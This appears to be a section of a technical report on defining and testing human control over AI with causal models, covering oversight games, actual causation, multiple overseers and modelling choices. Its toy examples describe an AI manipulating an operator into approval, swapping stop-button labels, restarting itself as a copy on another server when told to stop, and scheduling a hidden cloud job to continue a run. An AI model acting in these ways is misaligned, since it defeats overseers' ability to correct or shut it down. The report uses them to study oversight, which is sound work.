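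Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study a closer model of human oversight. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct the AI only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Both receive the same reward, which in one experiment includes a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and a cost of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. When the AI's proposed action is unsafe and oversight would replace it with a safe one, the shared payoffs from that single step are:

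| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

"Ask and oversee" is an equilibrium in which the human's decision determines whether the unsafe action goes ahead. "Act and trust" is also an equilibrium, although it is far worse for both the AI and the human. If the AI acts, overseeing only makes both worse off, and if the human trusts, so does asking. In this equilibrium, the human's decision doesn't affect whether the unsafe action goes ahead, even though the AI and the human want exactly the same thing.

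Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium exists whenever some pair of policies is safe, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find one. Training did find one in their experiments, where two language models, one playing the human, learned to perform simulated office and household tasks together. In risky situations the AI asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the "human" oversaw 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 and 2.7 per cent in safe ones. Real overseers might not learn to coordinate so well, and Overman and Bayati leave testing this to future work.

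Once an AI is deployed, we can test the policy it has, but a guarantee made before training needs to hold in every equilibrium the training might reach. Even small games can have many equilibria. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) finds eight in a game where one side chooses how explicit a threat to make and the other decides whether to attack.

A developer can also try to choose the equilibrium. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games*, give the example of a household robot that can cook or help a person take out the trash. If they take it out together, each gains 2. If the robot cooks and the person calls in outside help, each gains 1. Both are equilibria, and while the robot's policy is to cook, nothing the person decides will get them the robot's help. Fixing the robot's policy to "help" in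 advance makes working together the person's best response. Their algorithm searches for such a policy, but someone has to tell it which outcome the person wants, and the person has to know what the robot's policy is.

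## When does the test misjudge who is in control?

Even with the AI's policy settled, counterfactual dependence can conflict with ordinary judgments about control. An operator may shut a system down but make no difference, because something else would have shut it down anyway. Another operator may change an outcome by accident. Some of these cases require fixing the test. In others, the ordinary judgment is about who caused the outcome or who is responsible for it, which is different from who was able to change it.

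### Backups and actual causation

Suppose an operator stops a run that has gone wrong, and an automatic backup would have ended it a moment later if the operator hadn't. Let R = 1 if the backup is armed, S = 1 if the operator's stop takes effect, and B = 1 if the backup fires. The operator's stop always works, and the backup fires only if it is armed and the operator hasn't stopped the run:

$$S = 1 - H, \qquad B = R\,(1 - S), \qquad Y = 1 - \max(S, B).$$

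With H = 0 and R = 1, the operator's stop ends the run (Y = 0) and the backup doesn't activate. Under do(H=1), the backup activates and ends the run instead. The run ends whatever the operator decides, even though the operator ended it in the first case.

Research on actual causation, which asks which events caused a particular outcome, has dealt with this pattern for decades. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give a legal example in which two fires advance on a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Many juries would call fire A the cause, although the house would have burned anyway. Halpern and Pearl's solution is to look for dependence while holding some other part of the model fixed. Halpern later simplified the definition. In the simplified version, as Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, restate it, X = x is an actual cause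 of Y = y in a context if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and Y = y both occur in that context.
- AC2: For some set W of other variables and some other value x′, setting X to x′ changes Y when we hold W at its actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal. If X is a group of variables, no smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

In the backup case, let W contain only B, which we hold at 0 because the backup didn't fire. Setting H to 1 then gives S = 0 and Y = 1, and the run continues. So the operator's decision is an actual cause of the run ending. The armed backup is not, because disarming it changes nothing while the operator's stop is in place.

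However, these conditions would make a poor definition of control. When an AI tops up a human's allotment to a fixed total, the human can't change that total. But if we hold the AI's contribution at its actual value, the total depends on the allotment, so the allotment counts as an actual cause of the total.

Lee and Bareinboim criticise the conditions with the example of a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights the same lamp. If we hold the unused circuit off, the lamp depends on the switch, so the switch's position counts as a cause of the light. Under their own definition, we can hold fixed only variables that changing X would not affect. The definition also requires that every step between cause and effect is itself a cause, and that the alternative value of X does not meet the same tests. This rules out both the switch and the allotment, since the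 AI's contribution changes with the allotment. The operator who acted before the backup still counts as a cause, at least if the model includes the steps in between.

Even a perfect definition of actual causation would not settle whether one variable could affect another. Halpern and Pearl call that question prospective and describe their own notion as retrospective. An investigator who wants to know what ended the run needs the retrospective notion, but an operator who wants to keep the run going needs to know what could still affect it, and that the backup will end it regardless.

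A backup can also make the average effect misleading. Suppose the operator's stop works with probability 0.9, and an independent backup ends the run with probability 0.8 whatever the operator decides. Then

$$P(Y=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.98, \qquad P(Y=0 \mid do(H=1)) = 0.8.$$

Adding the backup reduces the average effect of the operator's decision from 0.9 to 0.18. The drop reflects a real loss, because the operator can now keep the run going only one time in five. But the low value doesn't mean that the system is hard to stop, since a run that the operator wants to stop is now more likely to end than it was without the backup.

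### Several overseers

Suppose three overseers vote on whether to stop a run, the majority decides, and all three vote to stop. Changing any one vote still leaves a two-to-one majority for stopping, so the outcome doesn't depend on any one overseer's vote, even though the three overseers decided it.

Averaging over contexts helps a little. If the other two overseers vote by tossing fair coins, they split half the time, and the remaining vote decides the outcome. But if each overseer votes to stop a dangerous run with probability 0.95, independently of the others, two of them split with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so a given vote matters in fewer than one dangerous run in ten. When votes are tested one at a time, competent overseers therefore seem to have less control than people tossing coins.

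The remedy is to intervene on several decisions together. A group G controls the outcome in context ε if some joint setting of its members' decisions would change it:

$$Y_{H_G = h}(\varepsilon) \neq Y(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for some } h.$$

If two of the overseers had voted to continue, the run would have continued, so any two of them have control together. Under Halpern's simplified conditions, each pair of votes is likewise an actual cause of the run ending, and AC3 holds because changing only one of the two votes would not have let the run continue.

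The original definition makes each vote a cause by itself, because it allows us to set other variables to values they didn't have. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists each drop a lit match, and either match alone would have burned down the forest. If we suppose that the second match was never lit, the fire depends on the first. The definition also requires that the forest still burns under this supposition when the first match is lit.

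Joint interventions also clarify the backup case. If the backup is a colleague with a second stop button, the operator and the colleague control the outcome together, because they could both have let the run continue. If the backup is automatic but someone chose to arm it, that person and the operator have joint control. If the backup is automatic and nobody can disarm it, no combination of human decisions would have kept the run going, so the test correctly classifies people as lacking control over whether it ends.

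The joint test assumes that the members of the group could act together. Three people in a room can agree to change their votes much more easily than millions of consumers can agree to change what they buy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* allows companies and even loose research communities to be in control, but treats a group's inability to come together and choose goals as a way of losing control. Without such a limit, almost anything would count as under human control, because some combination of choices by enough people would change it.

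### An overseer who rightly does nothing

Suppose an overseer watches an AI at work, sees nothing wrong and lets it continue. The outcome depends on the overseer's decision, because a decision to stop would have ended the run. The test therefore gives the intuitive answer, as long as the model treats "do nothing" as one of the overseer's decisions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) hold that this oversight makes no causal difference to the particular output, which would have been the same with nobody watching. But they compare the overseer's presence with the overseer's absence, whereas the test compares one decision with another.

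We can find out what the overseer's presence contributes by comparing the rule "stop if something goes wrong" with the rule "never stop". The two rules have the same result in this run but different results in a run that goes wrong. Baum and Laux also value watchful inaction because the overseer would have prevented a defective output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, go further and count trust in a well-functioning system as part of the most demanding form of effective oversight. By that standard, the number of times an overseer steps in is a poor measure of how much control they have.

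### Having alternatives and guiding what happens

Philosophers have argued over a similar problem since Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would use threats, hypnosis or brain tampering to make him decide in favour. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Frankfurt argues that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, because his lack of alternatives played no part in what he did.

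*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the common reply that Black must rely on some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a twitch of the face (Frankfurt's example). Jones could have given a different sign, so he had an alternative. But it is a weak alternative, because a different sign would have made Black intervene, and Jones would still have done the same thing.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. Regulative control involves having alternatives. Guidance control requires only that the action come from the person's own way of deciding, and that this way of deciding be moderately responsive to reasons. Jones has guidance control but not regulative control, and Fischer and Ravizza consider guidance control enough for responsibility. Earlier, in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer had agreed with Frankfurt that responsibility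 need not require control at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other philosophers who deny that responsible agency has anything to do with the freedom to do otherwise.

Either the human overseer or the AI can be Black, with the other as Jones. If the human is Black, the AI does what the human wants without prompting, and the human could have changed the outcome at any time. If the AI is Black, the human approves a plan for their own reasons, but the AI would have manipulated them into approving it if they had been inclined to refuse. Even if the human is fully responsible for the approval, they couldn't have prevented the plan. People want control over AI systems so that they can prevent bad plans, and guidance control isn't enough for that.

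The causal test can miss the second case if it intervenes in the wrong place. Let T = 1 if the human is inclined to approve, and M = 1 if the AI manipulates them:

$$M = 1 - T, \qquad H = \max(T, M), \qquad Y = H.$$

The human always approves, so H = 1 and the plan goes ahead. Under do(H=0), which overrides the manipulation and everything else that affects H, the plan doesn't go ahead, so the human is in control according to the test. Intervening on the human's inclination T, which is what they would decide if left alone, gives the opposite answer, because under do(T=0) the AI manipulates the human and the plan still goes ahead. So if an AI can influence the decision, we should also intervene on T.

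Responsibility without dependence also appears in proposals about AI. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the others to a human. They call a bad outcome inevitable if it would also have occurred with a human deciding every case. If the AI decides such a case without referring it, they hold the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism responsible, even though a referral would not have prevented the outcome. They justify this by what a responsible AI should have expected at the time, including the possible benefit of asking for help.

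### When dependence isn't enough

The opposite error occurs when a person's decision changes the outcome but gives them no useful control over it. Suppose a software fault turns off an AI's spending limit when an operator changes the display language. Whether the AI overspends then depends on the operator's choice of language, but the operator doesn't know this. If they learned of the fault, they could use the language menu to restrict the AI's spending, even though the causal link between the menu and the spending would be the same as before.

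The AI that inverts every instruction raises the same difficulty. Only an operator who knows about the inversion can steer it, but the outcome depends on the operator's decision in the same contexts whether or not they know.

A third operator decides to stop a run, becomes nervous, and spills a drink on the server before reaching the button. The run ends, as the operator wanted, and it wouldn't have ended without the decision. Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) treats the problem these chains pose as a reason to give up causal theories of action and base an account of action on control instead. Averaging over contexts deals with most such accidents. If the button is broken and decisions to stop cause a run-ending spill one time in a hundred, the average effect is only 0.01. Averaging doesn't help with the language menu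 or the inverted instructions, which work the same way every time.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux keep the causal approach but distinguish two positions a human can occupy. A human is "in the loop", or has a constitutive role, if the process can't produce an output without their contribution. A human is "on the loop", or has a corrective role, if the process produces an output by default but the human can prevent, change or override it. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. They draw the line causally because the familiar spatial metaphors hide it. A well-known scale of automation, for example, places "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" at neighbouring levels, as if they differed only in degree.

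A test that compares only approval with refusal can't distinguish these arrangements. The difference appears once the model also includes the case where the human doesn't respond.

| Human's response | Approval required | Time-limited veto |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | AI acts | AI acts |
| Refuses | AI doesn't act | AI doesn't act |
| Doesn't respond | AI doesn't act | AI acts |

If the human is asleep or has a thousand requests to deal with, the last row is the one that counts.

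The distinction supplements the causal test. Baum and Laux say that being in the right causal position is usually necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. Someone who approves everything without looking is in the loop, since nothing happens without them, but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux therefore argue that the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, may protect people better than the EU's data protection law, under which, as worded, the only test is whether a decision was based "solely on automated processing". They also define oversight as a corrective role. This seems partly a matter of words, because someone who examines each request carefully before approving it also reduces risk, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles.

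Corrective control can also come before the event. A self-driving car brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene, but a human may be able to set how sensitive the brakes are. The test would detect the human's control if applied to that earlier decision, but not if applied at the moment of braking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so its user sets rules, values and conditions for referring cases back, then revises them after seeing the results.

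Baum and colleagues build on an existing account of "meaningful human control", which requires a system to track the relevant human reasons, meaning that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. This is also a counterfactual test, but it varies the human's reasons instead of the human's decision. An AI could pass it while ignoring everything its user says, provided it worked out the user's reasons some other way. A second condition, tracing, requires someone involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. Neither condition guarantees that a decision to stop would have any effect, so they can't replace the causal test.

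### Four requirements for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive four requirements from it. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), they are able to carry the action out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions).

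Causal power comes closest to the causal test. Sterz and colleagues define it as the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. In this report's terms, these are causally idle decisions. The other requirements add to causal power. The operators who don't know about the software fault or the inverted instructions lack epistemic access. Someone whose attention inevitably wanders while monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars lacks self-control.

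The fourth requirement, fitting intentions, belongs in a definition of good oversight and shouldn't be part of a definition of control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person is a bad overseer but has a great deal of control over who gets in.

Sterz and colleagues say that the first three requirements together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They define self-control as the ability to decide on any path of action in one's situation and follow through, and say they mean guidance control. But Jones, in Frankfurt's example, has guidance control even though he can decide in only one way. This mismatch between the definition and guidance control matters little for oversight, because an overseer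 with no alternative can't avert anything, but it suggests that whether someone is responsible doesn't reliably show whether they could have changed the outcome.

The opposite mistake is to assign responsibility to people who have no power to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. People in this position may notice that they lack control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. However, these results measure how people felt, and people can also feel in control when they have no effect, such as when they press a button that does nothing.

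Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, since a factory robot and an admissions system require different amounts. Their requirements are therefore more useful as a checklist for designers than as something to compute from a model.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* departs furthest from the causal test. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. One reason is that definitions from engineering don't apply well in other settings. A teacher can be in control of a class, and a party in control of a country, without the physical means of intervention that an engineer has in a power plant. Another reason is that influence over things is valuable mainly for what it helps people achieve, so a farmer with a great harvest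 will still go hungry if he can't cook.

On this view, people don't need direct control over AI systems as long as they can still get what they want. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though every AI system involved would have stopped when told to. Those systems would still pass a test of whether they respond to human decisions.

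According to the paper, anyone in control needs four things: the ability to set goals and change them later, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and goals that fit with those of the people and systems they rely on. A delivery company, for example, depends on its drivers wanting to arrive on time. Pressing a stop button is a form of intervening, so the causal test as stated so far covers only that part of the second need.

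We can bring the two approaches closer by intervening on the human's goal. Let G be the outcome the human wants, and let the human choose H according to what they believe will bring it about. For the AI that inverts instructions, with a stop mechanism that works nine times in ten,

$$P(Y=0 \mid do(G=\text{end})) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if the human knows about the inversion,} \\ 0 & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

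The human who knows chooses "continue" and usually gets the run to end, while the human who doesn't know chooses "stop" and never gets it to end. Similarly, changing the first operator's goal for the AI's spending has no effect, because the operator doesn't connect spending with the language menu. This version of the test is right in both cases and still uses only interventions in a causal model, but the modeller now has to describe what the human believes.

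The goal-based definition doesn't settle every case. It counts a goal as a foregone conclusion if inaction would reliably achieve it. In the backup case, the operator therefore seems not to control the ending, which agrees with the causal test. But the definition also allows people to achieve their goals through a system of people and devices. If the backup is part of the operator's own system, its success could count as the operator's. The paper leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two people could apply the definition to the same system and disagree.

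People who have learned to want little may also satisfy the definition too easily. Suppose an AI assistant offers three options, and its user gradually stops wanting anything else. The user then sets attainable goals and reliably achieves them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* can answer that losing the ability to set goals in some area is itself a loss of control, and it gives the example of recommender systems that radicalise their users. But intervening on G won't detect this loss, for the same reason that intervening on H missed the manipulation. The intervention replaces the user's goal regardless of how the user came to have it.

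## How does the verdict change with the variables and graph chosen?

When an AI would have manipulated a human into approving a plan, the test gave opposite results depending on whether we intervened on the approval or on the inclination behind it, even though the situation was the same. Modellers make many such choices, and each can reverse the verdict.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, hold that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but that once a modeller has chosen a set, the world determines which equations are true of it. A traffic engineer may blame a crash on the road design and a sociologist may blame it on the pub near the highway, and both may have their equations right. A verdict on human control therefore depends on the variables chosen but is not arbitrary. Anyone who disputes it can name a missing variable or a false equation.

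### Which variable counts as the decision

Suppose an operator has two buttons on a screen. The left one stops the run, the right one lets it continue, and the operator presses whichever carries the label they want. Let I be the choice the operator intends and B the button they press, with 0 for stop and 1 for continue. The AI controls the labels and can read the operator's notes, so it knows I. It swaps the labels (D = 1) only when the operator wants to stop:

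$$D = 1 - I, \qquad B = \begin{cases} I & \text{if } D = 0, \\ 1 - I & \text{if } D = 1, \end{cases} \qquad Y = B.$$

Whatever the operator wants, they press the right-hand button and the run continues. Intervening on the press, do(B=0), ends the run, so the operator is in control if the press counts as the decision. Under an intervention on the intention, do(I=0), the AI swaps the button labels and the run continues, so the intention has no effect on whether it does.

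*Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) describes a similar gap. An author wants to know whether romance or science fiction sells better. In the sales data, a book's genre is the label the bookseller gives it, but the author can only choose what to try to write. An experienced science fiction writer may turn out a poor romance. A devious author could write a book that any reader would call science fiction but the bookseller's algorithm would label romance. In both cases, the effect of do(genre = romance) in the model may be a bad guide to the book's sales.

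If the intention can affect the outcome only through the press, testing the intention is stricter. Any change of intention that alters the outcome must first alter the press, and setting the press to the same value directly would alter the outcome too. The swapped labels show that the reverse doesn't hold. But if the AI ignores the buttons and acts on the operator's notes, the intention affects the outcome and the press doesn't, so neither test can replace the other. It is safer to model the whole chain, from the intention through the press to the signal that reaches the machine, and intervene at each point. In the example, this would show that control is lost between I and B.

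### How finely the outcome is described

Now suppose the AI responds to "stop" by ending its main process and starting a copy on another server. Let P = 1 if the main process runs and C = 1 if the copy runs:

$$P = H, \qquad C = 1 - H, \qquad \max(P, C) = 1.$$

Whether the main process runs depends on the human's decision in every context. Whether anything runs doesn't depend on it in any context.

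Whenever a coarse description of the outcome changes, a finer one changes too, so a finer description makes the test easier to pass. Too much detail makes the test worthless. For example, if the outcome includes the system's logs, and the logs record which button the operator pressed, the outcome always depends on the operator's decision. The modeller should therefore describe the outcome in terms of what people want to be able to prevent, which here is any copy running at all.

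Halpern and Hitchcock advise against including variables whose values are logically related. In their example, one variable represents whether Martha says hello and another represents whether she says it loudly. An intervention that sets the first to "no" and the second to "yes" makes no sense. The variables "the main process runs" and "some process runs" have the same problem, because the main process can't run while nothing runs. A better model has P and C as its variables, and whether anything is running follows from their values.

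The decision variable also needs enough values. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss soldiers who obey the higher-ranking officer when a sergeant and a major disagree. If the model records only whether each officer orders a march, it can't represent a disagreement, so each officer's variable needs a third value for giving some other order. Similarly, a model of two supervisors who each either say "stop" or say nothing can't show whose instruction the AI follows when one says "stop" and the other says "continue".

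Leaving out time can make the equations contradictory. Suppose an operator stops a run if it has deleted files, and the AI deletes files whenever the run continues. Let H be 1 if the operator lets the run continue and 0 if not. With a single variable F for deleted files, the equations are H = 1 − F and F = H, which have no solution. If F₁ stands for deletions before the decision and F₂ for deletions after it, the equations become H = 1 − F₁ and F₂ = H. These have a solution, and in them the operator controls the later deletions but not the earlier ones. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, count it against a set of variables if those variables don't give rise to well-defined equations.

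### Arrows that nobody drew

Suppose a developer models a system as H → A → Y, with A = H and Y = A. The human's decision settles whether the run continues. But the AI also has credentials for a cloud service, where it has scheduled a job J that will carry on the run, so that

$$J = 1, \qquad Y = \max(A, J) = 1.$$

In the developer's model, the average effect of deciding to stop is 1, but the true effect is 0. The AI does obey, as the developer assumed, but obeying doesn't have the effect the developer expected. Omissions can also hide control that people do have, such as when the model leaves out the switch that cuts the power. That mistake is less dangerous because it leads people to add unnecessary safeguards.

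An arrow allows a direct effect but doesn't require one, because a function's output need not depend on every input. Omitting the arrow rules out any direct effect. A modeller who is unsure whether to include an arrow and wants to avoid false claims of control should therefore draw it, and then consider functions whose output depends on that input.

Some missing links can't be drawn in an ordinary diagram. *Discovering Agents* found one in the published analysis of the recommender that earns its reward from predicted clicks instead of real ones. The diagram contains no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward. But if the developers train the click predictor on past users, a change in how people react to posts changes the predictor, which changes the reward and so the system's policy. Only a mechanised graph can show this route, because it runs through the parameters that govern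 the events of a session rather than through the events themselves. The paper concludes that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no such arrows lead into the mechanisms of the ordinary variables and utilities. It also grants that the recommender's designers probably had in mind a predictor built some other way, though the diagram alone doesn't show this.

### Decisions that people can carry out in several ways

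Epidemiologists have long argued about what it means to intervene on body mass index (BMI). Diet, stomach surgery and amputation all lower it, but they affect health very differently. Johnston and colleagues use this example to ask which of these actions, if any, do(BMI = 25) represents.

The decision to stop an AI has the same ambiguity. Suppose an operator can stop a run from a console, which works 90 per cent of the time, or by sending the AI a chat message, which works 20 per cent of the time. If three quarters of past stops came from the console, and the choice of method had nothing to do with the state of the run, the record gives

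$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.725.$$

No operator faces a probability of 0.725. If the company closes the console, the figure drops to 0.2, although neither method has become less reliable. Giving H three values fixes this: continue, stop by console, and stop by message.

Johnston and colleagues think the splitting needn't go as far as Pearl's view would require. They quote him as saying that a model can't predict an action's effect unless one specifies which variables the action affects and how. They find this too strict. Someone who changes their diet also walks down different supermarket aisles and smells different food in the kitchen, but nobody has to rule out effects from each of these before concluding that losing weight will help that person's heart.

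They instead propose an assumption they call "precedent", which is that people have already done everything the decision maker can do, in all the circumstances that might apply, and that the data include the results. They prove that three things together justify treating an action as an intervention on a particular variable: precedent, an observed conditional independence, and a technical assumption related to the idea that causal mechanisms don't depend on one another. Precedent seems reasonable for routine stop requests to a system that has been in use for a year. It fails for an emergency stop that nobody has ever pressed, and it is doubtful for any request to a newly trained model.

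### Adding variables to a correct model

Even a causal model with no mistakes leaves things out. Halpern and Hitchcock asked in 2010 whether a verdict of actual causation could keep alternating as someone adds variables to a model. They thought a lawyer should be able to object to a model taken from such a sequence. If the verdict stayed the same from some point on, that would be a strong reason to accept the model at that point as sufficient.

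Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, answered this question only for "conservative" additions of variables, which reveal more detail without contradicting anything in the old model. The contexts stay the same, so a new variable brings no new randomness. Also, if we set all the old variables but one, the remaining one takes the same value in both models.

Plain counterfactual dependence of Y on H stays the same in every conservative extension. Halpern proves that any statement about interventions that mentions only the old variables has the same truth value in the extension as in the original model. This result covers the condition $Y_{H=h}(\varepsilon) \neq Y(\varepsilon)$, which mentions only H and Y. The average effect also stays the same, because the contexts and their probabilities are unchanged.

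The cloud job J is not a conservative addition, because setting H and A to 0 ends the run in the developer's model but not in the larger one. The theorem guarantees a verdict only when the model omits detail, not when it omits a causal path.

Actual causation is less stable because its definition lets us hold other variables fixed, and each new variable gives us another one to hold. Halpern's results concern the older definition, in which we may hold variables at values they didn't actually have. He discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. In our version, an operator leaves a security filter on during a day when nobody attacks the system.

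| Variables in the model | Does the system's safety depend on the filter? | Is the filter an actual cause of its safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, safety | No | No |
| Filter, safety, attack | No | Yes |
| Filter, safety, attack, attack blocked | No | No |

In the second model, if we suppose an attack, the system is safe only if the filter is on. In the third model, the system is safe only if there is no attack or the filter blocks it. The definition requires the filter to still secure the outcome when we return some variables to their actual values. The filter didn't actually block anything, so if we suppose an attack and hold "attack blocked" at "no", the system is unsafe even with the filter on. The second column never changes because there was no attack that day, so the system would have been safe with or without the filter.

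Halpern constructs an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, and proves that the answer alternates between "no" and "yes" from each model to the next.

Halpern then shows that taking normality into account stops the alternation for single events. Suppose we rank possible situations by how normal they are, and accept a supposition only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. Suppose also that it is abnormal for any newly added variable to depart from the value its equation gives it in the actual context. Then adding variables can change the answer for a single event from "yes" to "no", but not from "no" to "yes". The answer for a combination of events can still go from "no" to "yes" to "no". In his example, two scanners record one vote. At first one scanner's record is a cause by itself, so the pair of records isn't a minimal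 cause. Adding a variable disqualifies the single record, which makes the pair a cause, and adding another disqualifies the pair.

Halpern calls the normality assumption "clearly quite a strong one", but thinks it may be reasonable in practice because the things we leave out of a model usually behave as expected. That may be good enough for assigning blame, but it is a poor fit for questions of control over AI, because the attacker or hidden process that the model omits is often what people worry about. Plain dependence is stable without any assumption about what is normal, which is another reason to define control by dependence instead of actual causation.

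Some definitions of causation aim to keep verdicts stable when the variables change. *How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow 2023) develops a theory in which adding variables never requires retracting a causal claim. Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* presents another theory, whose verdict stays the same when an inessential variable is removed.

### Finding the decisions by experiment

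The modeller also chooses which nodes to mark as decisions, and *Discovering Agents* offers a way to test this choice. It defines an agent as a system that would choose by a different rule if its actions had different effects.

Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start choosing left. But if the experimenter also makes the mouse land on a random square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is.

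This pattern identifies the mouse's choice as a decision. The rule behind the choice changes when something downstream works differently, and stops changing when the choice no longer has any effect. Getting the cheese counts as the utility because the mouse adapts to changes in it for its own sake, and not for the sake of something further downstream. The paper proves that an algorithm based on such experiments recovers the correct diagram, with every decision and utility labelled, under five assumptions. Roughly:

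- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utility, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents choose optimally in every situation, and know about each experimental change to how things work.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same way.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of something downstream.
- The experimenter can make any variable respond to its parents in any way.

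The last assumption is rarely realistic outside a software simulation. The second assumption excludes most people. A tired operator who approves everything, even after someone explains that the button now does the opposite, would count as an ordinary variable rather than a decision maker. A trained AI whose weights no longer change generally fails the test too, though the training process that produced it passes. Similarly, a thermostat passes only if we include its designers.

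These results matter less for the basic test of control than for incentives and for interventions that agents know about in advance. The basic test uses do(H=h), which works the same way whether H is a decision node or an ordinary variable, while the other two depend on who is optimising what.

The failure of the first assumption is more awkward, because designers of helpful AI want the human and the robot to share a utility. When the two share one, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so the experiment doesn't separate the human's decisions from the machine's. The paper leaves this problem to future work.

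The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. If a modeller leaves out a decision, the algorithm instead labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. So if an operator gives orders and software only passes them on, a model without the operator may present the software as the decision-maker. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that whether a system is an agent at all depends on where we draw its boundary, which causal variables we use, and what we count as a goal and as adaptation. One of their examples is a learning program whose random number generator can be placed inside or outside the boundary.

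The verdict also depends on where we draw the boundary around the human. If we draw it around an operator together with the AI assistant that drafts their decisions, the outcome may depend on the pair's decisions even when nothing the person does makes a difference. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave open which principles should guide the choice of frame. For questions of human control, at least one principle seems hard to deny, namely that no part of the AI under test should count as part of the human.

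### Moving between coarse and detailed models

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Let K be a detailed version of the human's decision and X a detailed version of the outcome. A function τ translates each value of K into a value of the simple decision H, and a function σ translates each value of X into a value of the simple outcome Y. The summary is correct if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

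$$\sigma\big(X_{K=k}(\varepsilon)\big) = Y_{H=\tau(k)}(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } \varepsilon.$$

When this holds, and every value of H has a detailed counterpart, the simple outcome depends on the simple decision in exactly the contexts where the translated outcome depends on the detailed decision, so the simplification doesn't change the verdict on control.

Translating both the console and the chat message into "stop" violates the condition, because in some contexts one ends the run and the other doesn't, so no function of "stop" can give the correct outcome for both. The AI that starts a copy of itself satisfies the condition under two different translations. "The main process runs" and "some process runs" are both correct summaries of P and C, but they give opposite verdicts. An abstraction can therefore be correct even if the modeller hasn't picked the outcome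 people care about.

A coarser diagram is sometimes a better guide than a more detailed one. Like the Q-learner, the "actor-critic" system in *Discovering Agents* seems to have no incentive to influence the world if the diagram marks only its "critic" as an agent, because the critic gains only by predicting rewards accurately. The algorithm finds a second agent, an "actor" that chooses actions using the critic's predictions, and the single-agent criteria aren't valid for two agents. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent shows the incentive directly.

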